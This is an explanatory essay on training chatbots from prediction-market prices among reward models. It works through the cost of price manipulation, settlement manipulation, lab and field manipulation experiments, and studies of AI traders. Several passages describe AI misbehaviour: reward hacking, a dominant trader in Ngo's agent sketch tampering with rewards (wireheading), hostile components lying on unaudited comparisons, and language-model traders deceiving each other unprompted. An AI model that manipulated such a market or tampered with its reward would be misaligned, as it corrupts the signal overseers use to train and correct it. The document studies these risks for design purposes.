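None of these experiments trains a chatbot on the price of a market among reward models. LASeR and BayesianRouter train chatbots but don't use bets. Luo and colleagues' experiment has stakes and independent answers, and Galanis's has a real market price, but neither trains a model on the result. Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2 with weights influenced by verified answers, but the task was to classify radio channels, which gave the model little opportunity for reward hacking.

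Another line of research puts the market inside the AI system being trained. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe systems in which simple programs bid for the right to choose the next action. The winner pays the previous winner, collects any reward from its action and then receives the next winner's bid. Programs therefore profit from leaving the system in a valuable position. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the reward with bids from "consumers" who want different outcomes, as a way to use feedback from people who disagree. These consumers would be paying for what they want, whereas the members of the proposed market predict an audit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't test the suggestion in an experiment.

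A direct test of the proposed market would train otherwise identical chatbots on the market price, on a plain average of the reward models' scores and on the reward model with the best audit record. Training would have to continue long enough for reward hacking to appear, and a separate panel would judge the chatbots' answers. The test should also include a chatbot trained on a single reward model that had been retrained using the same number of audits. If that chatbot did best, the audits would have been more useful as training data than for settling bets.

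## What does it cost a rich trader to push the price?

None of those experiments included a manipulator, a trader willing to pay to make the price wrong. A manipulator might be an overseer with a stake in one answer, or a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products. The formulas for the LMSR and the Kelly market show how far such a trader can move the price and how much it loses by doing so.

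### The loss in an LMSR market

A trader who moves the forecast from p to p′ receives b ln(p′_i / p_i) if outcome i happens. If the true probabilities are r, the trader's average payment is

b Σ r_i ln(p′_i / p_i) = b [D(r‖p) − D(r‖p′)],

where D(r‖p) = Σ r_i ln(r_i / p_i) is the relative entropy. This is the extra log loss, in nats, that a forecaster suffers on average by saying p instead of r. It is zero if the two forecasts are the same and positive otherwise. When the price is right to begin with, p equals r and the first term disappears, so the manipulator loses b D(r‖p′) on average.

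Suppose answer A has a 0.2 chance of winning the audit, the price is 0.2 and b is 100. A manipulator who moves the price to 0.8 gains $138.6 if A wins and loses the same amount if B wins. Since B wins 80% of the time, the manipulator loses $83.2 on average. The manipulator has to deposit $138.6 to make the trade.

| New price of A | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $2.6 | $13.4 |
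| 0.5 | $19.3 | $47.0 |
| 0.8 | $83.2 | $138.6 |
| 0.99 | $318.6 | $438.2 |

Pushing the price slightly away from the true chance costs very little, because the average loss grows roughly with the square of the push. If A's true chance is 0.49, moving its price to 0.51 costs only 8 cents on average. This change hardly matters if the chatbot trains on the price itself, but it reverses the result if the developer only records which answer is ahead.

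The trader also loses less when audits are rare. If the panel audits 2% of comparisons at random, the average loss from moving the price from 0.2 to 0.8 falls to $1.66, because nobody settles the bets on the other 98%.

The formula also depends on the market maker. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) studies one that follows a constant product rule. It holds y yes shares and n no shares, quotes n/(n + y) as the price of yes, and keeps y × n constant when someone trades. Suppose it opens at 0.5 and can lose at most $69.3, like the LMSR with b = 100. A manipulator who moves its price from 0.2 to 0.8 loses $62.4 on average, less than in the LMSR, but one who moves it from 0.2 to 0.99 loses $498, much more than in the LMSR.

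### Who can push the price back?

A trader who knows that the true probability is 0.2 expects to gain the $83.2 that the manipulator expects to lose by moving the price back from 0.8 to 0.2. This reward is the market's main defence, but the trader must deposit $138.6 to make the full correction. A trader with only $20 can lower the price no further than 0.655.

In the next table, A's true chance and opening price are both 0.2. A manipulator spends $300 on A, then honest traders with $100 between them push the price back as far as they can.

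| b | Price after the manipulator's purchase | Price after the honest traders respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 0.353 |
| 1,000 | 0.407 | 0.369 |

A small b looks safest here only because the manipulator spends everything at once. With b = 10, moving the price from 0.2 to 0.8 costs $13.9, and so does moving it back. The money stays tied up until the audit, so the manipulator can afford 21 pushes and the honest traders only seven corrections. A larger b makes both pushes and corrections more expensive.

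The manipulator can also wait until just before trading closes. Nobody then has time to correct the price, so the sponsor collects the $83.2 that a corrector would have expected to earn. The developer makes money on average but trains the chatbot on a false price.

### The limit in a Kelly market

In a Kelly market, the price is the average of the members' forecasts, weighted by wealth. Suppose a manipulator has a share w of the money and reports s, while the other members' forecasts have a weighted average of m₀. The price is then

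m = ws + (1 − w)m₀ = m₀ + w(s − m₀).

The most extreme reports are 0 and 1, so a manipulator with a share w of the money can move the price at most a fraction w of the way from the others' price, m₀, to 0 or 1. If it holds 30% of the money and the others' price is 0.9, the lowest price it can reach is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. It would need more than 44% of the money to bring the price below 0.5, so that the wrong answer leads. If the others' price were 0.6, 17% would be enough.

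A manipulator that reports 0 loses its entire share if A wins. If B wins, its share rises from 0.30 to 0.81, because settlement multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.63). When A's true chance is 0.9, the manipulator loses 73% of its share on average, but one time in ten it gains control of the market.

The regret theorem of Beygelzimer and colleagues also limits the total damage. Together, the other members act like a single Kelly bettor with forecast m₀ and wealth 1 − w, so over all audited comparisons the market's log loss can exceed theirs by at most ln(1/(1 − w)). For w = 0.3 this is 0.357 nats, and one extreme lie reaches that limit, since ln(0.9/0.63) = 0.357. But if the panel audits only 2% of comparisons at random, the manipulator can repeat the lie about 50 times on average before it loses its money in an audit.

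These limits assume that nobody can bring in money from outside. If the honest members have $300 and the developer lets a newcomer deposit $700, the newcomer can move the price from 0.9 to 0.27 without having made any accurate forecasts. The developer can prevent this by keeping all wealth as entries in its own ledger.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with "whales", traders who have far more money than the rest. A biased whale shifted the price in proportion to its budget share multiplied by the error in its valuation, much like w(s − m₀) above. The shift was temporary, but it lasted longer when other bettors followed the price or learned slowly.

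Each simulated bettor forms a new estimate by giving weight s, its stubbornness, to its old estimate and 1 − s to a fresh, noisy signal of the truth. With s = 0.3, the typical value in the simulation, less than a tenth of an initial error remains after two steps. With s = 0.9, the error takes 22 steps to shrink that much. A fixed reward model corresponds to s = 1, so it never follows the whale but also never learns from new signals.

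### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that the possibility of manipulation can make a market more accurate. It adapts a model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders profit by hiding their orders among uninformed ones. The manipulator has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the market price's distance from that target. The other traders don't know the target.

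If other traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by a certain amount, they subtract that amount when they interpret its orders, so the expected push has no effect on prices. The manipulator can still surprise them by pushing more or less than they expected, but these surprises act like random orders, which informed traders profit from.

A simple case of Kyle's original model shows how a manipulator could make the price more accurate. Suppose the value of an asset has a standard deviation of $0.20, and uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares. A single trader who learned the value would expect to make half the product of these numbers, or $10. If learning it costs $15, nobody does, and the price contains no new information. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles the standard deviation of the uninformed orders, the expected profit rises to $20, so a trader pays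 the $15, and the average squared error of the price falls by half.

In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that a manipulator's order does move the price in the intended direction if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed. But more informed traders enter the market beforehand because they know manipulators may be present, and this makes prices more accurate on average. Hanson describes this as a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

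### What the argument assumes

The crucial premise is that traders look for information when it is profitable. In the first version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), traders could already choose how much effort to put into becoming informed. Siemroth's theoretical model of election markets gives the premise some support, because in it a few well-funded traders who choose to acquire information can correct the price even if traders start with biased opinions.

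A frozen reward model gathers no new information, and its forecast stays the same whatever the price. A program that places its Kelly bets will stake more when the price is further from that forecast, but the formula for the clearing price already includes that response. The manipulator's losses therefore make the other models richer without improving their forecasts.

An AI overseer that can search the web or run code could respond as the theory requires if the reward covers its costs. In the LMSR example, correcting a price of 0.8 to 0.2 earns an average of $83.20 if an audit is certain, but only $1.66 if the panel audits 2% of comparisons. The overseer would also have to finish its research before the chatbot trained on the price. When large bets reveal a disagreement, the developer could instead investigate and retrain a component, but the improvement would then come from the developer's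 work.

Hanson and Oprea also assume that traders have no budget limits. That assumption fails in the Kelly market, where a manipulator with 30% of the money can hold the price of A at or below 0.7 even if every other member becomes certain that A will win. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded, single-minded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to gather information.

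Their traders are also risk-neutral, which means they care only about expected profit. Suppose a trader with $100 believes that A has a 0.2 chance, and finds the LMSR price at 0.8 with b = 100. A risk-neutral trader would spend all $100 and lower the price to 0.29. A trader that maximises expected log wealth would stop at about 0.49, because going further would risk too much of its money.

The model also assumes that traders know how strongly the manipulator cares about the price. That knowledge helps only traders who can use it to discount suspicious orders, and fixed reward models can't. The Kelly price is just an average of the members' reports, weighted by wealth, so even a fully predictable bias remains until the manipulator loses its money through audits. If a member with 30% of the wealth always reports 0, every price is 30% below what the others would have set.

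Even where all the premises hold, the benefit is better accuracy only on average. Training a chatbot on the price pushes it toward answers that are overpriced, so a manipulator could make most prices slightly more accurate and still cause harm by inflating the price of one kind of answer.

### Changing the verdict

A rich trader may prefer to corrupt the settlement rather than the market's forecasting. The trader in the earlier example, who moves A from 0.2 to 0.8 with b = 100, gains $138.6 if A wins and loses $138.6 if B wins. If it can raise A's chance of winning the audit above one half, for example by influencing the panel, the push becomes profitable on average. Honest traders who bet against it then lose money, and the market gives more influence to the trader who corrupted the verdict.

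*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong signs of this kind of manipulation on the betting site Polymarket. It studied a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute period. A trader could buy the contract, then buy Bitcoin just before the period ended to push its price above where it started. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on the exchange Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period, and the resulting price movements partly reversed soon afterwards.

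They classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When the contract gave one side a 90–100% chance just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time. It lost 34% of the time if a late push went against it. In the manipulated periods, 821 accounts made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. (Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits, so they did not observe anyone's intentions directly.)

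In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which soon covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. Under the same rule for identifying manipulators, 921 accounts made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in a 79-day period after it.

Hanson and Oprea's argument offers no protection here, because better-informed traders would learn to predict the corrupted verdict. An audit should therefore avoid settling bets on something that one person can easily change. If bets paid out according to the average rating of six independent auditors, bribing one would move the payout by at most a sixth of its range.

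### Changing what counts as reward

A trader could gain still more by choosing the standard used to judge predictions. Traders in the proposed market only predict the panel's verdict, but a developer might be tempted to let the most successful ones choose the auditors or write their instructions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has sketched a model of a mind that shows where this could lead.

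Ngo's agent consists of many traders who share one currency. They bet in a prediction market on what the agent will observe, bid in an auction to control its actions for a number of steps, and vote on which actions earn reward and which states of the world have value. They earn money by predicting accurately and taking actions that bring reward, and spend it on bids, votes and computation. Traders who think in similar ways can merge to save on computation. The traders who predict or act most successfully therefore come to dominate the agent's values. The proposal is an informal sketch, without proofs or experiments.

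One commenter objected that this leads by default to wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with how it is assigned. A rich trader could vote to reward something it finds very easy, then use the money it earns to keep that rule in place. Ngo first replied that people do something similar when they join a cult and then look for evidence that it is right. The aim should therefore be to make this outcome unlikely, since no design can rule it out.

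Ngo then gave reasons to think it would not happen by default. If a task pays $100 and several traders can do it, they will bid close to $100 for the right to act, which leaves almost no profit. To profit, the rich trader would have to reward something only it could do, which Ngo thought would be much harder. Other traders could also keep earning money from predictions, whatever the rich trader did to the rewards.

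Ngo also suggested that extra spending on votes should bring diminishing returns, perhaps through quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² dollars. Suppose one trader has $900 and ten others have $10 each. If each vote cost a dollar, the rich trader would win by 900 to 100. Under quadratic voting, it can buy 30 votes, while the others can buy about 32 in total. But if it could split its money equally among ten accounts, it could buy about 95 votes, so this defence works only if the organiser can stop traders from using false identities.

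The commenter was only partly persuaded. Diminishing returns would help, though they would slow down good new ideas as well as bad ones. But a trader that already had most of the money might not need a task that nobody else could do, because it could keep outbidding everyone for the right to do an easy one. Ngo's argument about rising bids shows that this would bring little profit, but a trader that only wants to stay in control may not need much. The commenter thought the only real remedies were to let other traders act occasionally at random or to give them unearned money, and disliked both.

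## What happened when experimenters paid people to mislead a market?

The formulas above give the cost of manipulation when the other traders behave as theory assumes. To see how people actually behave, economists have set up small laboratory markets and paid some participants to mislead the rest. The manipulators failed in the earlier experiments but did better in later ones, which rewarded misleading people much more than trading well.

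### Bonuses for moving the price

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) reported one of the earlier experiments in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe its design in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one amount for half the traders and a different amount for the other half, so the traders could work out the payout only by combining their information. In some markets, certain traders also received a bonus based on the median trade price, which gave them a reason to push prices up.

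The bonus did not make prices less accurate. The other traders knew which way it pushed bids and adjusted for it. A trader who knows that a high bid may come from someone chasing a bonus can sell to that person instead of concluding that the asset is valuable.

The manipulators had reason to hold back because they bore their own trading losses and each benefited when another paid to raise the price. It is also unclear how much they could have reduced the market's accuracy. Deck and colleagues report that the market found the right amount without manipulators, but Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) say in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that it did not fully combine the traders' information even then.

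*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues) added observers who watched the market but could not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private hint that was right two times in three. Observers earned a fixed sum for guessing the value correctly. The manipulators shared a target value, unrelated to the truth, and earned more when more observers guessed it. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. But the observers could answer only 0 or 100, so the experiment would have missed manipulation that lowered an observer's confidence from 99% to 51%.

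Deck and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz in which the manipulator was a robot that bought early and sold late, whatever the price. The robot raised the average price when the asset's value was low and some human traders knew the value. But it had no significant effect on the last price, and little effect in other cases. The robot made money, while the human traders lost some.

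In *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation*, Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero (2026) rebuilt this experiment with simulated traders. The traders' assumed personalities determine how long they wait between trades, how much data they study and how much risk they take. The researchers did not test these assumptions on real traders, so the simulation cannot replace repeating the experiment with people.

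### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues deliberately gave their manipulators every advantage. In their market, eight traders bought and sold shares worth 100 units of experimental money if a hidden event was "black" and nothing if it was "white". Each trader again had a hint that was right two times in three. If n of the eight hints pointed to black, the best estimate of its probability was

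1 / (1 + 2^(8 − 2n)),

so five hints for black and three for white gave 0.8. There were 20 rounds of three minutes, and traders started each round with 300 units, worth $1.50.

Forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between black and white. Putting 85 on black paid 71 if the event was black and 15 if it was white, while an even split paid 50 either way. Forecasters therefore had a reason to move further from an even split as they became more confident.

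In 16 of the 20 rounds of the main treatment, one manipulator joined the market with 1,200 units, a third of all the money. Manipulators knew what the event was and did not keep their trading profits or bear their losses. They earned $6.25 for a round if the forecasters put half their money on the wrong event, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. The other participants knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

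The table shows correlations with the best estimate from all eight hints, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| | No manipulator | No manipulator, 50% more money | With manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters' bets | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

In the middle column, the market held as much money as it did with an active manipulator, so extra money alone doesn't explain the collapse. The range at the bottom right covers three groups of ten forecasters, and the groups differed in experience. The ten complete beginners did worst. Their bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the actual event, so they tended to back the wrong one.

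This evidence is striking but limited, because Deck and colleagues ran only one session per treatment, each with a single group of eight traders. The manipulators already had a day's experience of these markets, while the other traders had none. The market was also inaccurate without a manipulator. Its average price was 60.5 when the shares turned out to be worthless and 70.7 when they were worth 100. With a manipulator, the averages were 55.0 and 59.2, a difference small enough to be chance.

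The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to care about profit. The other traders lost 9% of their money on average, which means the manipulators gained about 18%. The LMSR calculation, in which a manipulator always loses on average, assumes that the starting price is right. In this experiment the price was often wrong, the manipulator knew the event, and they could make many trades at different prices in one round.

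The manipulators had no single strategy. In the last four rounds, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat. In about half of their rounds they mainly accepted other people's bids and offers, and in the rest they tended to place bids and offers that others accepted. But rounds with a manipulator had more trades, about 26 on average compared with 16 in rounds without one. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so they affected prices more than the list of open bids and offers. The number of open bids minus the number of open offers was still higher on average when the event was black, and the forecasters who earned most relied on this difference instead of the price.

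### The cost of suspicion

Choo and colleagues started with a market that worked much better. Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four "managers" and ran for 14 rounds. In each round, one of three states was true. Half the traders learned that they could rule out one false state, and the other half learned that they could rule out the other. The traders then had two minutes to trade three securities, one for each state.

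The managers saw the prices of all trades and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 units if the winning policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched a false one, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo.

Two of the eight traders were potential manipulators. In manipulated rounds, they gained 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state that these two knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either other policy. Each trader started a round with cash and securities worth 250 units in total, so a successful deception was worth far more than a trader could lose in the market.

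In seven sessions, everyone learned before each round whether it included manipulators. In the other seven, only the two potential manipulators learned this, and everyone else knew just that there was a 50% chance.

| Manipulators | Do the others know? | True state has the highest price | Votes that follow the highest price | Managers choose the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 92.9% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
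| None | No | 95.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Two | Yes | 75% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Two | No | 68% | 58.0% | 42.9% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices pointed to the true state as often as before, but the managers trusted them less. If each manager's vote had decided the policy, their votes would have earned an average of 237 units, compared with 374 for always following the highest price. (The fall in correct policies from 92.9% to 76.2% is slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.)

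Actual manipulators made the prices worse, but the prices still contained useful information. If managers had trusted the prices fairly readily, they would have earned 180–230 units when they knew about the manipulators and 130–175 when they didn't. Their actual votes were worth about 78 units in both cases, less than the 100 they could have had by ignoring the market. Many managers voted against the market, and they showed no sign of improving with experience, although they learned after each round whether it had included manipulators.

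In five of the 14 sessions, however, the managers would have done better in the manipulated rounds by keeping the status quo than by following the price.

Choo and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, which compared markets with group discussions when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets were more accurate, but both participants and outside observers trusted the group discussions more.

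### Why the results differ

The manipulators' incentives probably explain much of the difference. Paid manipulators in the two earlier experiments received a bonus on top of their trading profits, so they had to weigh the bonus against those profits. Deck and colleagues removed the trading losses, and Choo and colleagues made the bonus much larger than the possible losses.

It also matters whether the other traders can recognise a manipulator's orders. In the 2006 experiment, they knew that any manipulation would push the price up. In Choo and colleagues' market, traders might know that manipulators were present, but not which state the manipulators were promoting.

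Suppose state 2 is true. Group 1, which includes the manipulators, knows that state 1 is false, and group 2 knows that state 3 is false. If everyone trades honestly, both groups will buy state 2, but only one group will buy each of the others. State 2 therefore has the highest price, which reveals the answer to everyone. If the manipulators buy state 1 and refuse to buy state 3, the prices of states 1 and 2 rise together and the price of state 3 falls. The honest traders in group 1 can still tell that state 2 is true. Group 2 can infer only that state 3 is false, which it already knew, because it can't tell which of the other two securities has honest buyers.

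In this theoretical model, the manipulators can hide the truth but cannot push the false state above the true one. More time wouldn't help group 2, because it has nothing more to learn from the prices. In the experiment, the manipulators had a quarter of the traders' cash and securities, less than the third that Deck and colleagues gave theirs. Telling everyone about the manipulators improved the prices only a little.

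The robot may have had so little effect on the last price because there was time left for correction. It bought early in the round and sold late, which undid its purchases. Deck and colleagues' manipulators could keep trading to the end, and in one round a manipulator took part in 82% of all trades.

None of these experiments tests Hanson and Oprea's theory that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because the experimenters fixed what each trader knew.

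### Which results apply to reward models?

The reassuring result from 2006 applies least to fixed reward models, which can't discount a suspicious bid, and more to AI overseers that can adjust for another member's known bias. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products would resemble Choo and colleagues' manipulators, since it could gain far more by succeeding than it could lose in the market.

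Traders in the experiments by Deck and colleagues and by Choo and colleagues also received a fresh budget each round, whereas the proposed market relies on inaccurate members losing money over time. Carrying money forward would not have stopped the manipulators in the experiment by Deck and colleagues, because they usually made a profit.

In a Kelly market, a component cannot profit from a comparison if it moved the price away from the verdict. Suppose a component assigns probability r to the winning answer, whose price is m with the component and would be m₀ without it. The component gains money only if r is above m. Since m lies between m₀ and r, m must then be above m₀, so the component has moved the price towards the verdict. The same is true in an LMSR market if each component trades only once per comparison, because the profit from a trade, b ln(p′/p), is positive only if the trade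 raises the probability of the actual outcome. A hostile component can still lie without losing money on unaudited comparisons, or earn money through accurate forecasts and spend it on a few lies.

Manipulation can also cost a trader nothing in a decision market, because the developer cancels the bets on options it doesn't use. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested such markets online and found that the amount of manipulation depended on how simple the setting was, including whether a trader was alone in the market.

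Unlike the human managers, a training algorithm follows the price without becoming suspicious. This avoids the harm caused by mistrust, but the algorithm will also follow a false price. A developer could reduce this risk by training only on comparisons where the price strongly favours one answer. In Choo and colleagues' manipulated rounds, the highest price was at least four times the second highest in 28 cases, and it matched the true state in 25 of them. But these cases were only a quarter of the manipulated rounds, so the developer might have to discard most of the comparisons. A manipulator who knew the rule could also try to create a large gap between the prices.

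### Experiments with AI traders

Results from human traders may not carry over to AI systems. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested language models in a type of laboratory market where people often create price bubbles. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. But stable prices among ordinary AI traders don't show that the market would withstand a hostile AI trader. Galanis cites a 2026 experiment by Saxena and others in which more advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones.

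Galanis also tested whether a misleading opening price would affect AI traders. The markets opened at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and on average the opening price had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price. At the hardest level, the bad outcomes were worse when the opening price was closer to the truth. This is a mild test of manipulation, because the traders had until the market closed to correct the price and nobody kept pushing it back. The traders sometimes deceived one another without being paid to, and their public comments became more deceptive after they read a summary of results from earlier markets.

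Begin and colleagues added hostile traders to their LMSR market of small chatbots and instructed these traders to identify the true answer and bet against it. In an adaptive version, a program skips a hostile trader's bet if the price of the true answer is already above a threshold, which saves money when the trader is unlikely to succeed. The best threshold was 0.65.

These traders follow an order and have no bonus to weigh against their losses, so they are closer to Deck and colleagues' manipulators than to the 2006 manipulators. But unlike Deck and colleagues' manipulators, they don't know the answer. A single copy of the same chatbot was right only about 70% of the time, so a hostile trader that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one and bets against it will support the truth by accident. A hostile component that knew the answer could do more damage.

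## What happened when people tried to move real betting markets?

The laboratory markets had about eight traders and lasted a few minutes. Real betting markets can run for months, and people usually risk their own money in them. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reviewed the evidence from these markets in 2004 and concluded that manipulation hardly affected prices except for a short time. A much larger experiment has since found that the effects of small pushes can last for at least two months.

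### A century of election betting

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet openly on elections for president, governor and mayor. For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) collected 3,701 prices from newspaper reports on 52 of these elections. In 1916, the busiest year, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Scientific polls did not exist until the mid-1930s, so newspapers printed the odds as forecasts. About four-fifths of the quoted odds favored the eventual winner.

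Political parties had a reason to move election betting odds. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation in New York City, and Republicans on Wall Street each reputedly kept a special fund for betting. In 1916 Democrats complained that Republicans were betting to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and discourage farmers from voting for him.

Rhode and Strumpf found 19 accusations of outright manipulation and 27 of bluffs or sham bets. The bluffs had little effect. When newspapers accused Republicans of manipulating a presidential race, the Democrat's price typically fell by about 2 cents on the dollar and recovered the next day. When newspapers accused Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents over two days, then fell sharply and returned to its earlier range within the week.

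Their figures for all races, including those for governor and mayor, are less reassuring. Five days after an alleged attempt to raise the Democrat's price, the price was still about 5 cents higher than on the day before the attempt. Half of the alleged manipulations happened in the last four days of a campaign, so some distortions may have lasted until the vote. It is also unclear how many of the accusations were true, since real news could have moved the prices.

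Recovery was much faster in an online market in 2004. On 15 October, one trader sold contracts on George W. Bush's re-election on the website TradeSports, and the price fell from 54 to 10 cents in about three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a slower attack in September, the price took about an hour to recover.

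The October trades were worth about $21,000, and buying the contracts back immediately would have cost the trader at least $2,700. But the *Wall Street Journal* covered the crash, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the attack succeeded even though the price recovered.

### Random trades and cancelled bets

Manipulation is hard to measure from past prices because nobody knows what the prices would have been without it. So in 2000 one of the two researchers made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange where people bet real money. Its presidential markets had about 1,000 active traders, each with a limit of $500.

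The exchange offered two kinds of contract on the election. One paid out on the candidate with the most votes, and the other paid an amount that depended on a candidate's share of the vote. Real news about the candidates should therefore affect both prices. The researcher traded only the first kind four times, only the second three times, and both four times, using a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which party to favour.

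These 11 trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the two markets. But a typical one in the vote-share market was nearly twice that market's average daily trading. The researcher traded late in the evening, when few others were watching, to give the price changes the best chance of lasting.

The trades raised prices by an average of 4% within half an hour. Half of this increase disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. When the researcher traded in only one market, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that other traders did not think the trades were based on news.

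Pushing both markets at once had a longer effect, with prices staying about 2% higher for twelve hours and taking about a day to return to normal. Rhode and Strumpf point out that someone with inside information would probably trade in both markets, so these trades looked more convincing. The trades also left other traders without an undisturbed price for comparison. However, with only 11 trades, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

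Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tried a similar test at racetracks by placing bets of $500 or $1,000 on horses and then cancelling them. He paired each horse with a control horse that had similar odds. The bets visibly changed the odds and attracted slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the bets as information while others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

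According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect was gone within about 20. Other bettors therefore did not follow the false signal for long, but the experiment does not show whether they would have corrected it if he had left the bets in place.

### How much of a push do traders undo?

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi first used a model to work out what should happen after someone manipulates the price. The traders in the model are cautious, disagree about the event and trade with a market maker that follows the constant product rule. If an outsider pushes the price up, traders who still think the event is underpriced sell some of their yes shares. Others now think it is overpriced and switch to no shares, while those who had already bet on no buy more. All these trades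 push the price back down.

However, the traders may not push the price all the way back. To do that, they would have to take the other side of the outsider's entire purchase, and cautious traders accept that extra risk only if the price stays somewhat wrong.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 traders with $100 each and beliefs evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The market maker started with 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares. After an outsider pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55, the traders undid only about 40% of the push. They undid more when there were more traders or when their initial beliefs were closer together. The push lasted longer if traders moved their beliefs towards the price, and it never faded if they adopted the price as their belief.

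The simulated traders maximise expected log wealth, which makes them Kelly bettors. This allows a rough calculation for the proposed market. Near a price of 0.5, a Kelly bettor with W dollars and belief p sells about 16Wp(1 − p) shares for each unit by which the price rises. In an LMSR market, it takes about 4b shares to move the price by one unit. (These are rates, and the actual moves are small.) The traders therefore undo a fraction

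S / (S + b), where S = 4 Σ W_i p_i (1 − p_i),

of a small push. The market maker in the simulation behaves like an LMSR with b = 1,000 near this price, and the formula gives 40%, as in the simulation.

If X, Y and Z had $100 each, they would undo only about 16% of a push with b = 1,000. With b = 100 they would undo about 66%, but the push would cost only about a tenth as much. Very confident traders adjust their bets less because of the factor p(1 − p), so if all three gave probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01, they would undo about 11% of the push even with b = 100.

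### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi then ran an experiment on Manifold, a website where users create and bet on their own questions. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until the price fell by 5 points, and left the third group alone. If traders had fully reversed these price changes, the average prices in the first two groups would have become equal again.

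| Time after the purchase | Gap between the yes and no groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points among the 771 markets that had not yet settled, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points. It is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week, as the model predicts.

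The next table compares how much traders reversed the push within a week in different kinds of market. Some questions also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting website, so an outside estimate was available for them.

| | Yes, or above the median | No, or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
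| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual level. Only about 76 of the markets were also on Metaculus. Rasooly and Rozzi randomized the pushes but not these features, so the experiment doesn't show that the features caused the faster correction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, traders undid only 37% of the push in a week.

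Manifold uses play money called Mana, which users could buy but not turn back into cash. During most of the experiment, they could donate it to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. They evidently cared about its value, because donations to one popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the week after Manifold announced that it would cut Mana's donation value by 90%.

But the stakes in each market were tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. Someone who reversed such a push near a price of 0.5 could expect to gain at most about 10 Mana, or 10 cents for charity. Many traders may not have thought it worth their time to correct the price.

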